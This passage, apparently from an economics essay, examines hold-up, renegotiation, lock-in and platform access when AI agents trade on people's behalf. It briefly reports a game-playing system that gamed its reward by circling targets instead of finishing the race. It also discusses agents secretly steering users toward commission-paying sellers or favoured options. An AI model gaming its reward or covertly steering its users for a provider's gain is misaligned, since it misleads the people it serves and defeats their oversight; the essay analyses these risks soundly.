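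Faster talks can weaken even an option that stays open. Watson and Wignall show that an open option at a constant price may have two self-fulfilling outcomes. The buyer may buy immediately because it expects no better terms, or it may leave the option unused because it expects the supplier to give in in the next round.

If the parties would split the value of the adapted unit equally in the next round, the buyer would get 11 by waiting instead of 7 now. Waiting is worthwhile if a deal in the next round is worth at least 7 ÷ 11, or 64 percent, as much to the buyer as the same deal now. That may not be true for a buyer that needs the unit urgently if each round takes lawyers several months. It would almost always be true if two agents could finish a round in seconds.

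A better contract can remove the incentive to wait. Watson and Wignall prove that an option price that changes over time can lead the buyer to purchase at once. Suppose each round of waiting reduces the value of a deal by 10 percent. The option price for an adapted unit could start at 15, fall to 14.3, 13.5, 12.6 and 11.6 over the next four rounds, and then stay at 10.5. In each round, the buyer gains slightly more by buying than by waiting for the next price. At 10.5, it gains 11.5, more than the 11 it could get from an equal split, so it has no reason to demand new terms. It therefore buys an adapted unit at 15 in the first round. The price never falls to 10, so a plain unit is never worth buying under the option.

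Agents could easily run such a schedule. If they exchange offers every second, they lose almost nothing by waiting one round, so the price has to fall in tiny steps over the same number of months.

Banning renegotiation can also waste a useful unit. Suppose the buyer's plans may change after the supplier has adapted the unit, reducing its value from 22 to 13. The buyer would then not use a binding option to buy at 15, and the unit would go unused. If *z* is the probability of such a change, the expected total gain is 22(1 − *z*) − 8. Trading a plain unit without a contract yields 10. If the value of a plain unit does not change, the binding option is better only when *z* is below about 18 percent.

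The parties would like to allow renegotiation when plans have really changed and forbid it when the buyer is just pressing for a lower price. Courts have long struggled to tell these situations apart. Holden and Malani cite a New Hampshire case from 1941 in which the court upheld extra pay for a contractor who unexpectedly hit rock while digging a cellar. In an 1859 Vermont case, a canal boat owner refused to release a merchant's oats without more pay, and the merchant gave in because the price of oats was falling. Holden and Malani conclude that parties should lock in their original terms only if they expect hold-up to cost more than inflexibility.

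Easy renegotiation is an advantage for some investments. In Edlin and Reichelstein's model, the seller invests efficiently even though the parties will often change the quantity later. If changing it were difficult, they would produce too much or too little. *Contracting on Time* shows that parties can support efficient investment with a series of fixed-term contracts that they constantly renegotiate, which would exhaust human negotiators but not AI agents. Göller (2019) finds that parties can often reach the best outcome even if they renegotiate before they report what they know under the contract, although banning renegotiation makes more outcomes possible.

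Easier renegotiation therefore threatens investment most when the investment benefits only the partner, as the supplier's does, and the contract lets the partner discard the old terms. When an investment lowers the investor's own costs, or the old terms remain available if talks fail, agents can adjust the terms easily without removing the reason to invest.

### Using code to rule out a new deal

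If the parties do want a binding option, they need to make their promise not to renegotiate credible. Holden and Malani imagine a machine that holds a party's cash and burns it if that party breaks the promise or if anyone tries to switch the machine off. A blockchain program could do something similar by sending the money to randomly chosen accounts and publishing their keys, so that anyone could take it. If a court later ordered one party to compensate the other for the penalty, the program could increase the penalty by the same amount.

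After the buyer lets the option on an adapted unit lapse, a forbidden sale would still create value of 22 for the parties to share, so a penalty smaller than 22 might not stop them. As in the reporting scheme, the buyer would have to deposit the 22 in advance. At 10 percent a year, the deposit would cost about 2.2, more than half of the net gain of 4 from adapting the unit.

A program can also miss deals made outside the contract. Suppose the buyer pays the full 15 for the adapted unit but insists on a discount of 4 on an unrelated order of spare parts. The program records payment in full, but the supplier has effectively received 11. Such a discount would be hard to find among thousands of deals between two firms' agents. Holden and Malani suggest penalizing any later trade between the parties at a lower price, or giving the program access to their messages and accounts. But a penalty on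 lower prices would also punish honest discounts when costs fall, and no program can monitor every conversation between employees.

AI agents might also make promises credible by letting each other read their code. Hadfield and Koh describe research on this possibility, including work by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and otherwise betrays it. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then betray them. People cannot commit themselves this way because they cannot show each other exactly how they will decide.

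In the hold-up example, the buyer could publish a short program that pays 15 for an adapted unit and makes no other offer. The supplier's agent would read it before spending 8. To rely on the program, the supplier also has to know that the buyer will run it and cannot replace it after the 8 is spent, when offering 1 would be more profitable.

A language model is much harder to read than a short program because it has billions of parameters and its instructions may be hidden. The supplier's agent could instead run a copy of the buyer's agent and see how it treats a seller who has adapted a unit. Yao and colleagues did essentially this when they questioned their buyers, and the results would have given the supplier good reason not to spend money on adapting the unit. Predicting the buyer's behavior helps only if the buyer's agent is trustworthy. To make a credible promise, the buyer would probably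 have to transfer the power to set the price from the language model to a simple program that neither the model nor the buyer could override.

The same technology could help a buyer exploit the supplier. If the buyer can lock in a new program after the supplier has adapted the unit, the buyer can choose one that offers 1 and never more, and that cannot use the option. The supplier's agent would read this program too, and could do no better than to accept.

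## Which investments stay tied to one trading partner

If AI made relationship-specific investments easy to move to another customer, it would reduce hold-up even if contracts stayed the same. How easy AI can make such a move depends on what ties the investment to the partner.

### What a cheaper rebuild is worth

Suppose a supplier spends $100,000 on software that connects its warehouse to one buyer's ordering system. Another buyer would pay the same prices but uses a different system, so the supplier would have to spend another $100,000 to serve it. The present buyer can therefore demand discounts worth up to $100,000, the supplier's quasi-rent, before the supplier would be better off leaving. If AI reduces the cost of a new connection to $10,000, the quasi-rent also falls to $10,000, and the supplier will leave if the buyer demands more than that.

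This assumes that the second buyer exists and that the supplier can switch immediately. If switching takes two months and costs $15,000 a month in lost profit, the current buyer can still demand up to $40,000.

A glass factory might sell 100 million bottles a year to the brewery next door. The next nearest brewery would pay the same price for delivered bottles, but trucking them there would cost the factory 3 cents each. The neighbor can push the price down by almost 3 cents a bottle, or about $3 million a year, and cheaper software doesn't change that. If the factory also has a $100,000 software link to the brewery, and AI cuts that part of its exposure to $10,000, its total exposure in the first year falls from $3.1 million to $3.01 million, or by 3 percent.

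AI can also help when an investment remains specific, by making it cheaper. In the hold-up example, the supplier must spend 8 to adapt the unit. Suppose 5 of that pays for engineering, and AI reduces this to 0.5. The adaptation then costs 3.5, less than the 6 that the supplier gains from it under an equal split, so the supplier adapts the unit. It would still refuse if it expected the buyer to name the price.

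### Sites, machines, spare capacity and deadlines

Williamson distinguished several reasons why an asset may be worth less to other customers. The glass factory is an example of site specificity, because its location ties it to the brewery. AI can plan cheaper truck routes to other customers, but it can't move the factory's furnace closer to them.

Steel dies that stamp the doors of one car model have physical specificity. AI can speed up the design of the next set, but the existing dies still fit only that model. A robot that can be retrained through software for a different part is easier to redeploy than a machine built for a single part. The benefit of AI therefore depends on how much of the investment went into design and programming rather than physical equipment.

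AI agents may help most with dedicated capacity, which is ordinary equipment that a supplier buys to serve one large customer. Suppose a box maker adds a production line for one retailer and earns $1 million a year from it. If the retailer left, the box maker could find only enough new customers to earn $400,000 in the next year. The retailer can use that potential loss of $600,000 to demand a lower price. If agents could find hundreds of small customers and raise the replacement earnings to $800,000, the potential loss would fall to $200,000. They would find fewer customers in a recession, when every box maker's agents would be looking.

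Timing can also tie a buyer to a supplier that would otherwise be easy to replace. An agent might have found new fishermen for the Alaska Packers' Association within minutes, but a ship would still have had to carry them north before the salmon season ended. Fast search helps more when the substitute can start immediately, as a new translator can on a document due that evening.

### Knowledge that AI can copy

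People also invest in learning about one partner's business, which Williamson called human asset specificity. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies the property-rights theory to such knowledge, such as what a café manager learns about the neighborhood's tastes. The model has two managers and a headquarters. Each receives the average of what it adds to the business across every order in which the three could join.

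Suppose a manager's extra effort adds a dollar when the manager works with headquarters, and would add 40 cents if the manager ran the café alone. If there is no gain from coordinating the two cafés, a manager who owns the café receives half of the dollar plus half of the 40 cents, or 70 cents. If headquarters owns the café, the manager receives only 50 cents. In the model, ownership by the manager is therefore better as long as nobody else can hold the local knowledge.

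AI can turn much of that knowledge into data that headquarters can store, for example by analyzing sales records. Headquarters can then own both the café and the knowledge. In the model, this arrangement is certain to be better if coordinating the cafés multiplies the value of extra effort by more than 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2.

AI can make a café manager's knowledge less specific by making it easier to redeploy, but only headquarters can redeploy it. Headquarters could pass the manager's methods to another café or to a replacement, and a manager who expects this has less reason to develop them. A principal that invests in teaching its own agent has a related problem, because it may come to depend on the agent's supplier.

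### Coal contracts and Fisher Body

Specificity affected how firms traded long before AI agents. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal mines and American power plants. Plants built next to a mine had much longer contracts than other plants. Contracts were also longer for western coal, which varies more in quality, so plants often have boilers designed for a particular supply. Large orders had longer contracts too, and a mine would have trouble selling that much coal to anyone else. A long contract reduces the number of times the parties must bargain after they have invested, so the results suggest that firms anticipate hold-up, though they don't measure how often it happens.

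Individual cases are harder to establish. The best known concerns Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher at cost plus a fixed percentage. According to Klein and colleagues (1978), demand then rose sharply, and Fisher exploited the contract by refusing to locate its plants beside General Motors' assembly plants. General Motors ended the problem by taking full ownership of Fisher in 1926.

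Coase disputed this account in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000). General Motors had owned 60 percent of Fisher since 1919, and Coase found that Fisher had in fact built plants near General Motors plants. In *The Fable of Fisher Body* (2000), Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber argued that the companies merged to coordinate production better. Benjamin Klein later defended a revised hold-up account centered on a plant in Flint, Michigan. After decades of work, economists still disagree about whether hold-up caused the merger, and mergers among firms that use AI agents will be at least as hard to interpret.

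### Software built for one firm

In early 2026, investors feared that companies would use AI to build their own business software instead of subscribing to it, and a major index of software companies fell about 25 percent in one quarter. Klotz (2026) considers that fear overstated for most kinds of software in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*. AI makes it cheaper to write a program for one firm's unusual process if someone can describe the process clearly. It helps less when the requirements are unspoken, keep changing or contradict each other.

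Development is also the smaller part of a program's cost. Klotz cites a common estimate that operation, maintenance and later improvements make up 60 to 80 percent of lifetime spending. A tenfold fall in development costs alone would therefore reduce the total by only 18 to 36 percent. Costs after development matter for the choice between building and buying, but less for hold-up, because a firm that leaves a partner avoids those it has not yet paid.

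A firm that owns its code is harder for a software vendor to exploit, but it may depend on whoever supplies the AI that maintains the code. Klotz expects this dependence to be weaker than dependence on a software vendor, because the firm can take its code to another AI supplier. Vendors, however, are adding AI features that make their products harder to leave. Klotz concludes that building software in-house has become most attractive for simple tools and for programs that set a firm apart from its competitors, while firms will mostly keep buying regulated and critical systems. The argument is conceptual and uses no new data.

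Shared technical standards can also make software less specific to one trading partner. Connecting 20 systems directly to one another takes 190 links, but connecting each to a common standard takes only 20. A supplier can then use the same link with every customer that follows the standard. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect AI agents to make this arrangement practical, partly because language models can translate between systems that describe the same data differently.

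But a new link doesn't move a company's records. Klein and Wieczorek point to systems of record, the databases that hold a company's official accounts, orders and customer data. To replace one, a company must transfer and reconcile the data, adjust every program that relies on it, and accept the risk of audit problems. If this adds $60,000 to the cost of the software link in the earlier example, AI reduces the cost of leaving from $160,000 to $70,000, a fall of 56 percent rather than 90. Agents may eventually make the transfer cheaper too.

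### Work that someone must answer for

Some work is hard to move because a particular person or firm must be able to defend the result. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) distinguishes where a user requests a task from where responsibility for it lies. An AI agent can easily send a task to an outside supplier, but a lawyer remains responsible for a filed brief even if an outside service has checked every citation correctly.

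Hydari and Muzaffar expect firms to outsource a task when they can check the output cheaply and transfer responsibility for it. If either condition fails, they expect firms to keep control of the evidence, review and approval. An auditor might buy software that extracts figures from invoices but keep the audit conclusion in-house.

The records and review procedures behind such a conclusion can become specific assets. An audit tool and the years of evidence and past decisions it is designed to search are more useful together than apart. If different firms own them, each can threaten to withhold its part. Hydari and Muzaffar use property-rights theory to argue that control should go to the party whose investment matters most. They also note that a supplier may tailor its service to one platform's agents, which exposes it to hold-up by that platform.

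Hydari and Muzaffar, like Klotz, offer theory and illustrations but no measurements. Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company in this field, report only anecdotal evidence that connecting a new tool through a shared standard takes about the same effort no matter how many tools are already connected.

### Smaller firms or larger ones

Coase's theory predicts smaller firms if AI makes markets cheaper to use and changes nothing else. Klein and Wieczorek predict this for industries where knowledge changes quickly, systems of record are easy to replace and shared standards are achievable. A specialist can spread the cost of keeping up with new rules or methods over many clients, while a large firm that does everything itself bears it alone.

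They expect less change where several suppliers' results must agree exactly, as in settling financial trades. If every pair of suppliers needs a separate check, five suppliers need 10 checks and ten suppliers need 45. The cost of checking can then outweigh the savings from using specialists.

AI also makes it cheaper to run a firm. Hadfield and Koh observe that many limits on firm size come from people, who communicate slowly and may shirk when nobody is watching. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can try to remove any reason to shirk. The agents also generate data as they work, and the firm can copy any resulting improvement to all of them. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which the cost of combining unrelated skills gradually falls until the economy suddenly shifts from many specialized firms to a few large ones.

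Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also predict larger firms, because AI lets headquarters handle more information. Suppose a chain has 20 cafés, and a manager's extra effort would add 20 percent as much value without headquarters' cooperation as with it. If headquarters can coordinate only five cafés, central ownership is certain to be better in their model only when coordination multiplies the value of effort by at least 4.9. If it can coordinate all 20, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. The research they cite links earlier information technology to more concentrated industries, but it doesn't test the far more capable AI they have in mind. They accept that people on the spot may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data.

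Both sides can be right about different industries, because the outcome depends on whether AI reduces the cost of using a market more than the cost of managing the same work within a firm. Hold-up is only one part of that comparison. A software team could become independent because its product is now easy to sell elsewhere, while the glass factory and the brewery could merge.

### A test with lawyers

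Legal work provides some data. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, start from a simple rule for when a company should do a type of legal work itself. Let *F* be the yearly cost of maintaining the necessary staff and knowledge, *c* the cost of each hour of work in-house, and *p* the hourly price of an outside firm. If *p* is above *c*, in-house work is cheaper once the company needs at least

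*q** = *F*/(*p* − *c*)

hours a year. With illustrative numbers, AI can move this threshold in either direction:

| Situation | *F* | *c* | *p* | Hours a year at which in-house work pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200,000 | $200 | $600 | 500 |
| AI lowers only the company's own costs | $100,000 | $100 | $600 | 200 |
| Outside firms also cut their price to $300 | $100,000 | $100 | $300 | 500 |
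| Outside firms cut their price to $200 | $100,000 | $100 | $200 | 1,000 |

Hold-up affects the rule by raising the price a company expects to pay. If a company expects its outside firm to raise the price from $300 to $350 once the firm knows the company's business well, the threshold in the third row falls from 500 hours to 400.

Companies have not yet brought much more legal work in-house. The share of American private-sector lawyers working outside law firms rose from 22.8 percent in 2010 to 28.7 percent in 2019, but only to 29.0 percent by 2024. Industries that adopted AI faster did not add noticeably more in-house lawyers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI's unreliability may be one reason. In October 2026, the leading model met every requirement on only about a quarter of the tasks in a test of complex legal work.

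The employment figures stop in 2024, so they can't show the effect of the much stronger agents of 2026. They also wouldn't reflect the extra work in-house lawyers do with AI without hiring colleagues. Zhang and colleagues cite the economist Luis Garicano for the opposing view that AI may erode specialists' cost advantage and shift work to their clients.

Individuals' behavior has changed more clearly. The share of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, in which a party had no lawyer stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent for nearly two decades, then reached 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. Since 2022, this share has risen 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases in the same districts, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends. The timing fits the spread of AI chatbots but doesn't prove that chatbots caused the increase.

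The largest law firms increased their revenue by 13 percent in 2025, although billable hours in a sample of them barely grew. Zhang and colleagues show how better competition can lead an expensive firm to raise its price. Suppose each hour costs the firm $200, and it has 100 clients who each want one hour. Half would pay up to $1,000 and half up to $700. The firm earns $50,000 if it charges everyone $700, but only $40,000 if it charges $1,000 and loses half its clients. If cheaper firms use AI to win 40 of the more price-sensitive clients, charging $700 earns only $30,000, so the firm raises its price to $1,000 and earns $40,000.

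Some clients may stay because their law firm has relationship-specific knowledge that a new firm would have to learn. For them, the higher price could be hold-up. Others may stay because they need unusually good judgment or a respected name. The revenue figures can't distinguish between these reasons, or show how much of the growth comes from higher prices for the same work rather than a shift toward more expensive work.

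## Dependence on the firm that supplies the agent

A principal can come to depend on an AI agent much as a client can come to depend on a law firm that knows its business. The agent becomes more useful as it collects information about what the principal wants, and the firm that supplies the agent (the provider) often stores that information. The dependence begins with the principal's instructions, which never cover everything.

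### Instructions as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a contract to a reward function, the formula that sets how much each result is worth to a machine-learning system. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets and never finishing the race. Its designers had not anticipated this, so their reward function had a gap, as a contract might.

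Rewards have gaps for much the same reasons contracts do. Designers cannot think of every situation, and they stop refining a reward when further work seems too expensive. Some goals cannot be turned into a reward with known techniques, much as some facts cannot be proved to a court. Designers may also release a system early and plan to correct its rewards later, as parties to a contract plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that gaps in rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

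Contract theory also suggests that weaker rewards may work better when a job is only partly measurable. An auto repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary ones, because it can count repairs but not honest diagnoses. Similarly, if a firm judges a purchasing agent only by discounts, the agent may choose suppliers who deliver late.

People cope with gaps in contracts partly through implied terms. Suppose a worker earns a fixed sum for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it or losing the job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. A rule against breaking things would not be enough, because breaking the vase might be justified if the boxes contained medical equipment that someone needed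 urgently. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest that AI systems need a way to consult the norms of the society around them.

Today's language models learn from human writing and can fill many gaps of this kind sensibly. Gaps about one person's tastes and circumstances are harder, because no general norm settles them. If the user doesn't step in, the result depends on how the provider trained the model and what instructions the provider gave it. Hadfield and Koh note that these instructions are generally hidden. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the provider then holds part of the residual right of control over its customer's purchases.

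### What a short conversation leaves out

Shahidi and colleagues give two reasons why an agent may not know what its principal wants. First, people cannot state all their preferences. Even someone with a firm opinion on every Netflix title could not practically rank the whole catalog for an agent. Second, agents misread the preferences people do state, or invent preferences that nobody expressed.

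People sometimes have no settled preference to state. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people form preferences instead of just asking for them. Its tests use economists' distinction between features that buyers can judge before a purchase, only afterwards, or not even then. All 100 simulated book readers could judge a book's genre before buying it, but only 39 could judge its emotional tone.

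Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent can learn from a short conversation. Anthropic employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books with one another. Each person also ranked 10 books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the agent's.

The agents ranked 61 percent of the pairs of books as their users did. With ten books, that is about 27 of 45 pairs on average, compared with 22 or 23 from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but the agents still lacked a lot of information about their users. They traded well, and the market fell short mainly because of this missing information, which better bargaining would not have supplied.

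The researchers then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

### People with weaker agents

An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), measured the difference between models in dollars. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco, for less than 10 minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee had a budget of $100. Their agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system without consulting the employees. In the market where participants went on to exchange the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

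The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The buyer's difference was about 12 percent of the average price, $20.05. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

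The participants did not notice the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred their results with Opus. If all 28 had chosen at random, there would be about a 17 percent chance of at least 17 choosing Opus.

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. Instructions about patience explained most of the variation in how agents divided the gain in Liang and Xu's negotiations, but patience was part of a formal bargaining problem in that study, whereas Project Deal's participants gave loose advice about style. A person with a weak agent therefore can't count on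 better instructions to compensate.

People who trade a lot gain the most from paying for a better agent. If the 12 percent disadvantage applied to all haggled purchases, a $100-a-year upgrade would pay for itself only for someone who spent more than about $820 a year on such purchases. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also warns that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality. Project Deal was a small pilot with volunteers from one company, and its models are now a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed. But people who do not notice a bad result have no reason to look for a better provider.

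### How teaching an agent creates lock-in

Better information can improve an agent's choices even if the model stays the same. One participant's agent in Project Deal bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. A list of his possessions would have prevented this. Over months, a user might supply such a list, correct the agent's mistakes, connect bank and email accounts, and set spending limits. Firms do similar work on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026) describes how the software company Asana runs Claude-based agents as teammates with defined roles and a shared memory.

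Much of this work is worth less with another provider, which makes it a relationship-specific investment. Even instructions that are easy to copy may work differently with a new model. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Catovic, 2026) describes a test at Funnel, which randomly assigned tasks on its internal data platform to Claude Opus 4.8 or to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights. GLM responded more than twice as fast at each step but took 14 percent longer to finish a task, because it used the company's data tools much more often, in one run repeating the same successful database query 254 times.

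Funnel's own saved instructions caused part of the problem, since some referred to database tables that did not exist. Opus could work around most such flaws. Funnel got GLM working properly and now uses a later version, so changing models took effort but was manageable. Funnel also ran its own platform, an advantage many users of AI agents lack.

When switching providers is costly, the current provider can charge more than its rivals. Suppose an agent costs $200 a year to run, and competing providers sell it at that price. A new user must also spend time worth $60 connecting accounts and granting permissions. In the second year, a rival still charges $200, but switching would cost the user another $60 in time, so the current provider can charge up to $260.

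Providers that expect to earn this extra $60 will compete for new users, which pushes the first-year price down to $140 if we ignore interest. The user then pays $140 + $260 = $400 over the two years, the same as without lock-in.

The discount may return only part of the later increase. Suppose the agent costs the provider just $20 a year to run, so that the second-year price can rise to $80. To return the full $60, the provider would have to pay each new user $40 in the first year. If it offers a free year instead, the user pays $80 over two years, twice the $40 they would pay without lock-in. The discount also shrinks if few providers compete. Shahidi and colleagues expect that if agent providers need their own models to succeed, the market for agents will become as concentrated as the market for the underlying models.

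### When a discount fails to protect the investment

Even a full discount can leave the user with too little reason to teach the agent. Suppose connecting accounts costs nothing, and the user can spend time worth $150 teaching the agent their preferences. This makes the agent worth $100 more to them in each of the two years, but the gain is lost if they switch providers. Teaching is efficient because it produces $200 of value for $150 of time.

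In the second year, a user who leaves loses the extra $100. Teaching a new agent would cost $150 and pay back only $100, so it isn't worth doing again. The current provider can therefore raise its price by up to $100.

| Provider's terms | Benefit of teaching over two years | Cost of teaching | Second-year price increase | Payment for teaching | User's gain from teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
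| Price fixed for both years | $200 | $150 | $0 | $0 | $50 |
| Price can rise in year two | $200 | $150 | $100 | $0 | −$50 |
| Price can rise, and every new user gets $100 off | $200 | $150 | $100 | $0 | −$50 |
| Price can rise, and only users who teach get $100 | $200 | $150 | $100 | $100 | $50 |

A discount for every new user doesn't lead users to teach the agent, because they receive it whether or not they do. Providers that foresee this will not offer the discount, because users who haven't taught the agent lose nothing by leaving, so the provider cannot later raise their price.

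Paying users to teach the agent works only if the provider can tell whether they have done it properly. The provider can see that someone has answered 200 questions, but not whether the answers were careful. For a large customer, the provider could do more of the work itself by sending staff to set up the agent. This shifts the cost to the provider, which can raise the price later.

A provider that must charge everyone the same price has less power over existing users, because a higher price would drive away new ones. Personalized prices remove this protection, and a provider can see how much each user has taught their agent.

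### Worse terms at the same price

A fixed price protects the user only if the service stays the same. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly usage limits for paid Claude subscribers without lowering the price. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of them. Such a change can be a reasonable response to high costs, but for the heaviest users it has the same effect as a price increase.

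Providers also replace models. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers within days, after many users complained. Replacing a model can destroy some of what users have invested in it, such as instructions they have refined by trial and error. This gives users less reason to invest, and it also weakens the provider's bargaining power. If the change destroys $60 of the $100 that teaching adds in the second year, the provider can raise its price by only $40 before the user is better off leaving.

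A provider can also earn money from sellers who deal with its users. Shahidi and colleagues expect that some agents will be free and funded by advertising. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents could favor certain marketplaces or let outsiders manipulate their choices. Suppose two sellers offer the same hotel room, one for $200 and the other for $210 with a 10 percent commission to the provider. An agent that books the more expensive room costs its user $10 and earns the provider $21.

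In the teaching example, the provider could do this ten times in the second year before a user who noticed would be better off leaving. The user would lose $100, as much as from the price increase, even if the contract fixed the subscription price. A ban on commissions would help only if someone could detect them, and users in Project Deal did not notice differences of a few dollars per item.

A biased agent can sometimes help its users. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI system deliberately biases its recommendations to push a monopolist's price down. For example, an agent might refuse to recommend an overpriced product that its user would still have bought, so the seller has to lower the price. Users benefit only if the provider wants to help them more than it wants the seller's commission.

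### Losing the ability to check

Users could protect themselves by reviewing what their agents do, but this takes time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that nontechnical employees would need about half the workweek to read everything their Claude agents produced. By August 2026, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions there waiting for a person. Few companies use agents this heavily, but a household with less time and expertise could reach the limit of what it can review with far fewer agents.

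Even experts who are paying attention often follow an agent's suggestion. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude's coding agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favor, and the analysts went with that option 86 percent of the time. If an agent had no influence on a choice between two options, agreement would average 50 percent. The analysts were not necessarily wrong, since such questions can have more than one reasonable answer. But a provider that wanted to steer its users could do it most easily when several answers are reasonable, because nobody could prove that the agent had chosen badly.

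Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's preferred choice in practice. A user who can overrule an agent but doesn't know what a fair price is has only formal authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can sometimes gain by staying uninformed, because the agent then has more reason to gather information. A user gains little from this if the agent uses the information to benefit the provider.

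People who no longer shop or negotiate can forget what a fair price is. Firms may have a similar problem if fewer people learn the work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the junior share of new technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27 to 9 percent. Its hiring managers increasingly look for judgment, which people have usually developed by doing junior work. These figures suggest how a firm could lose the skill to check an agent, though they don't show that anyone has lost it.

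A user can keep some of this ability cheaply by occasionally giving the same task to a second provider's agent. If the second agent finds the hotel room for $200, the user learns that the room was available at that price, which the first agent's explanation might not have shown.

### Can agents make it easy to change agents?

AI agents also make switching providers cheaper. The software that reduced the cost of a new warehouse link could copy settings, reconnect accounts and translate old instructions for a new model. A new agent could read the old one's records and ask the user only about what they leave out. Suppose this cuts the cost of teaching a replacement from $150 to $30. The current provider can then raise its price by at most $30, and the user gains $200 − $150 − $30 = $20 from teaching the first agent. If teaching the first agent also became cheaper, the user would gain more.

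This reply assumes that the new agent can get the records. Providers benefit from bringing users' information in, and Anthropic's website has a page for importing memory into Claude. Their incentives to let it out are mixed. A provider that credibly promises full export can attract users who would not otherwise bother to teach an agent. But once those users have taught it, the provider gains by making the export slow or incomplete.

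The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation partly addresses this problem. It lets people obtain, in machine-readable form, personal data they have provided to a company, if the company processes it under a contract or with their consent. Under guidance from EU regulators, this data includes records of a person's activity but not conclusions the company has drawn from them. A user could therefore obtain a list of past purchases but perhaps not the agent's summary of their tastes. Only individuals have this right, so a firm could not use it to move its purchasing agent's records.

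The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, also covers business customers. It requires cloud providers to help customers switch, and the law as adopted bans switching charges from January 2027. But providers can withhold their own trade secrets, and another company's model may still respond differently to the same instructions.

Even a partial export can make teaching worthwhile. In the teaching example, if the user can carry half of the yearly benefit to a new provider, the current provider can raise its price by only $50, and the user breaks even on teaching. If the user can carry more than half, the user comes out ahead.

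To reach that point, the export may need more than a list of facts about the user. It should include the user's corrections and the decisions that prompted them, because these can reveal preferences the user never stated. Workflows need to be in a form other models can follow. A set of past tasks with known good results would let the user test a new agent before relying on it. Such a test could have exposed GLM's repeated queries early.

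Permissions are harder to move, because a bank or an employer may have granted access to one provider's software but not another's. The user must be able to cancel the old agent's access and give the same powers to the new one. Shops and other platforms must also be willing to deal with the new agent.

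## Platforms that can refuse a user's agent

An agent that shops for someone often has to log in to that person's account at a store. The store is not a party to the agreement between the user and the agent's supplier and has promised them nothing, but it can block the agent at any time. By then the user may have spent hours teaching the agent how they like to shop, and the supplier may have adapted it to the store's pages, filters and checkout. Much of that work is useless elsewhere, so both the user and the supplier depend on the store to keep allowing the agent.

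### Agents that users bring and agents that platforms lend

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent by who provides them. A "bring-your-own" agent carries the user's instructions and data from site to site. A "bowling-shoe" agent belongs to the platform, which lends it to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes.

A user's own agent can compare prices across stores and apply the same preferences at each, but a platform may slow or limit its access. A platform's agent needs little setup and can draw on the platform's internal data. But it may steer the user toward products that suit the platform and never mention that a rival sells the same thing for less.

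When users bring their own agents, a platform saves computing costs and takes on less liability, but it learns less about its customers and has fewer chances to steer them. Shahidi and colleagues think some platforms might eventually make customers use an agent the platform prefers. One of the five economists, Andrey Fradkin, worked for Amazon when they wrote this.

### Dividing a gain among three parties

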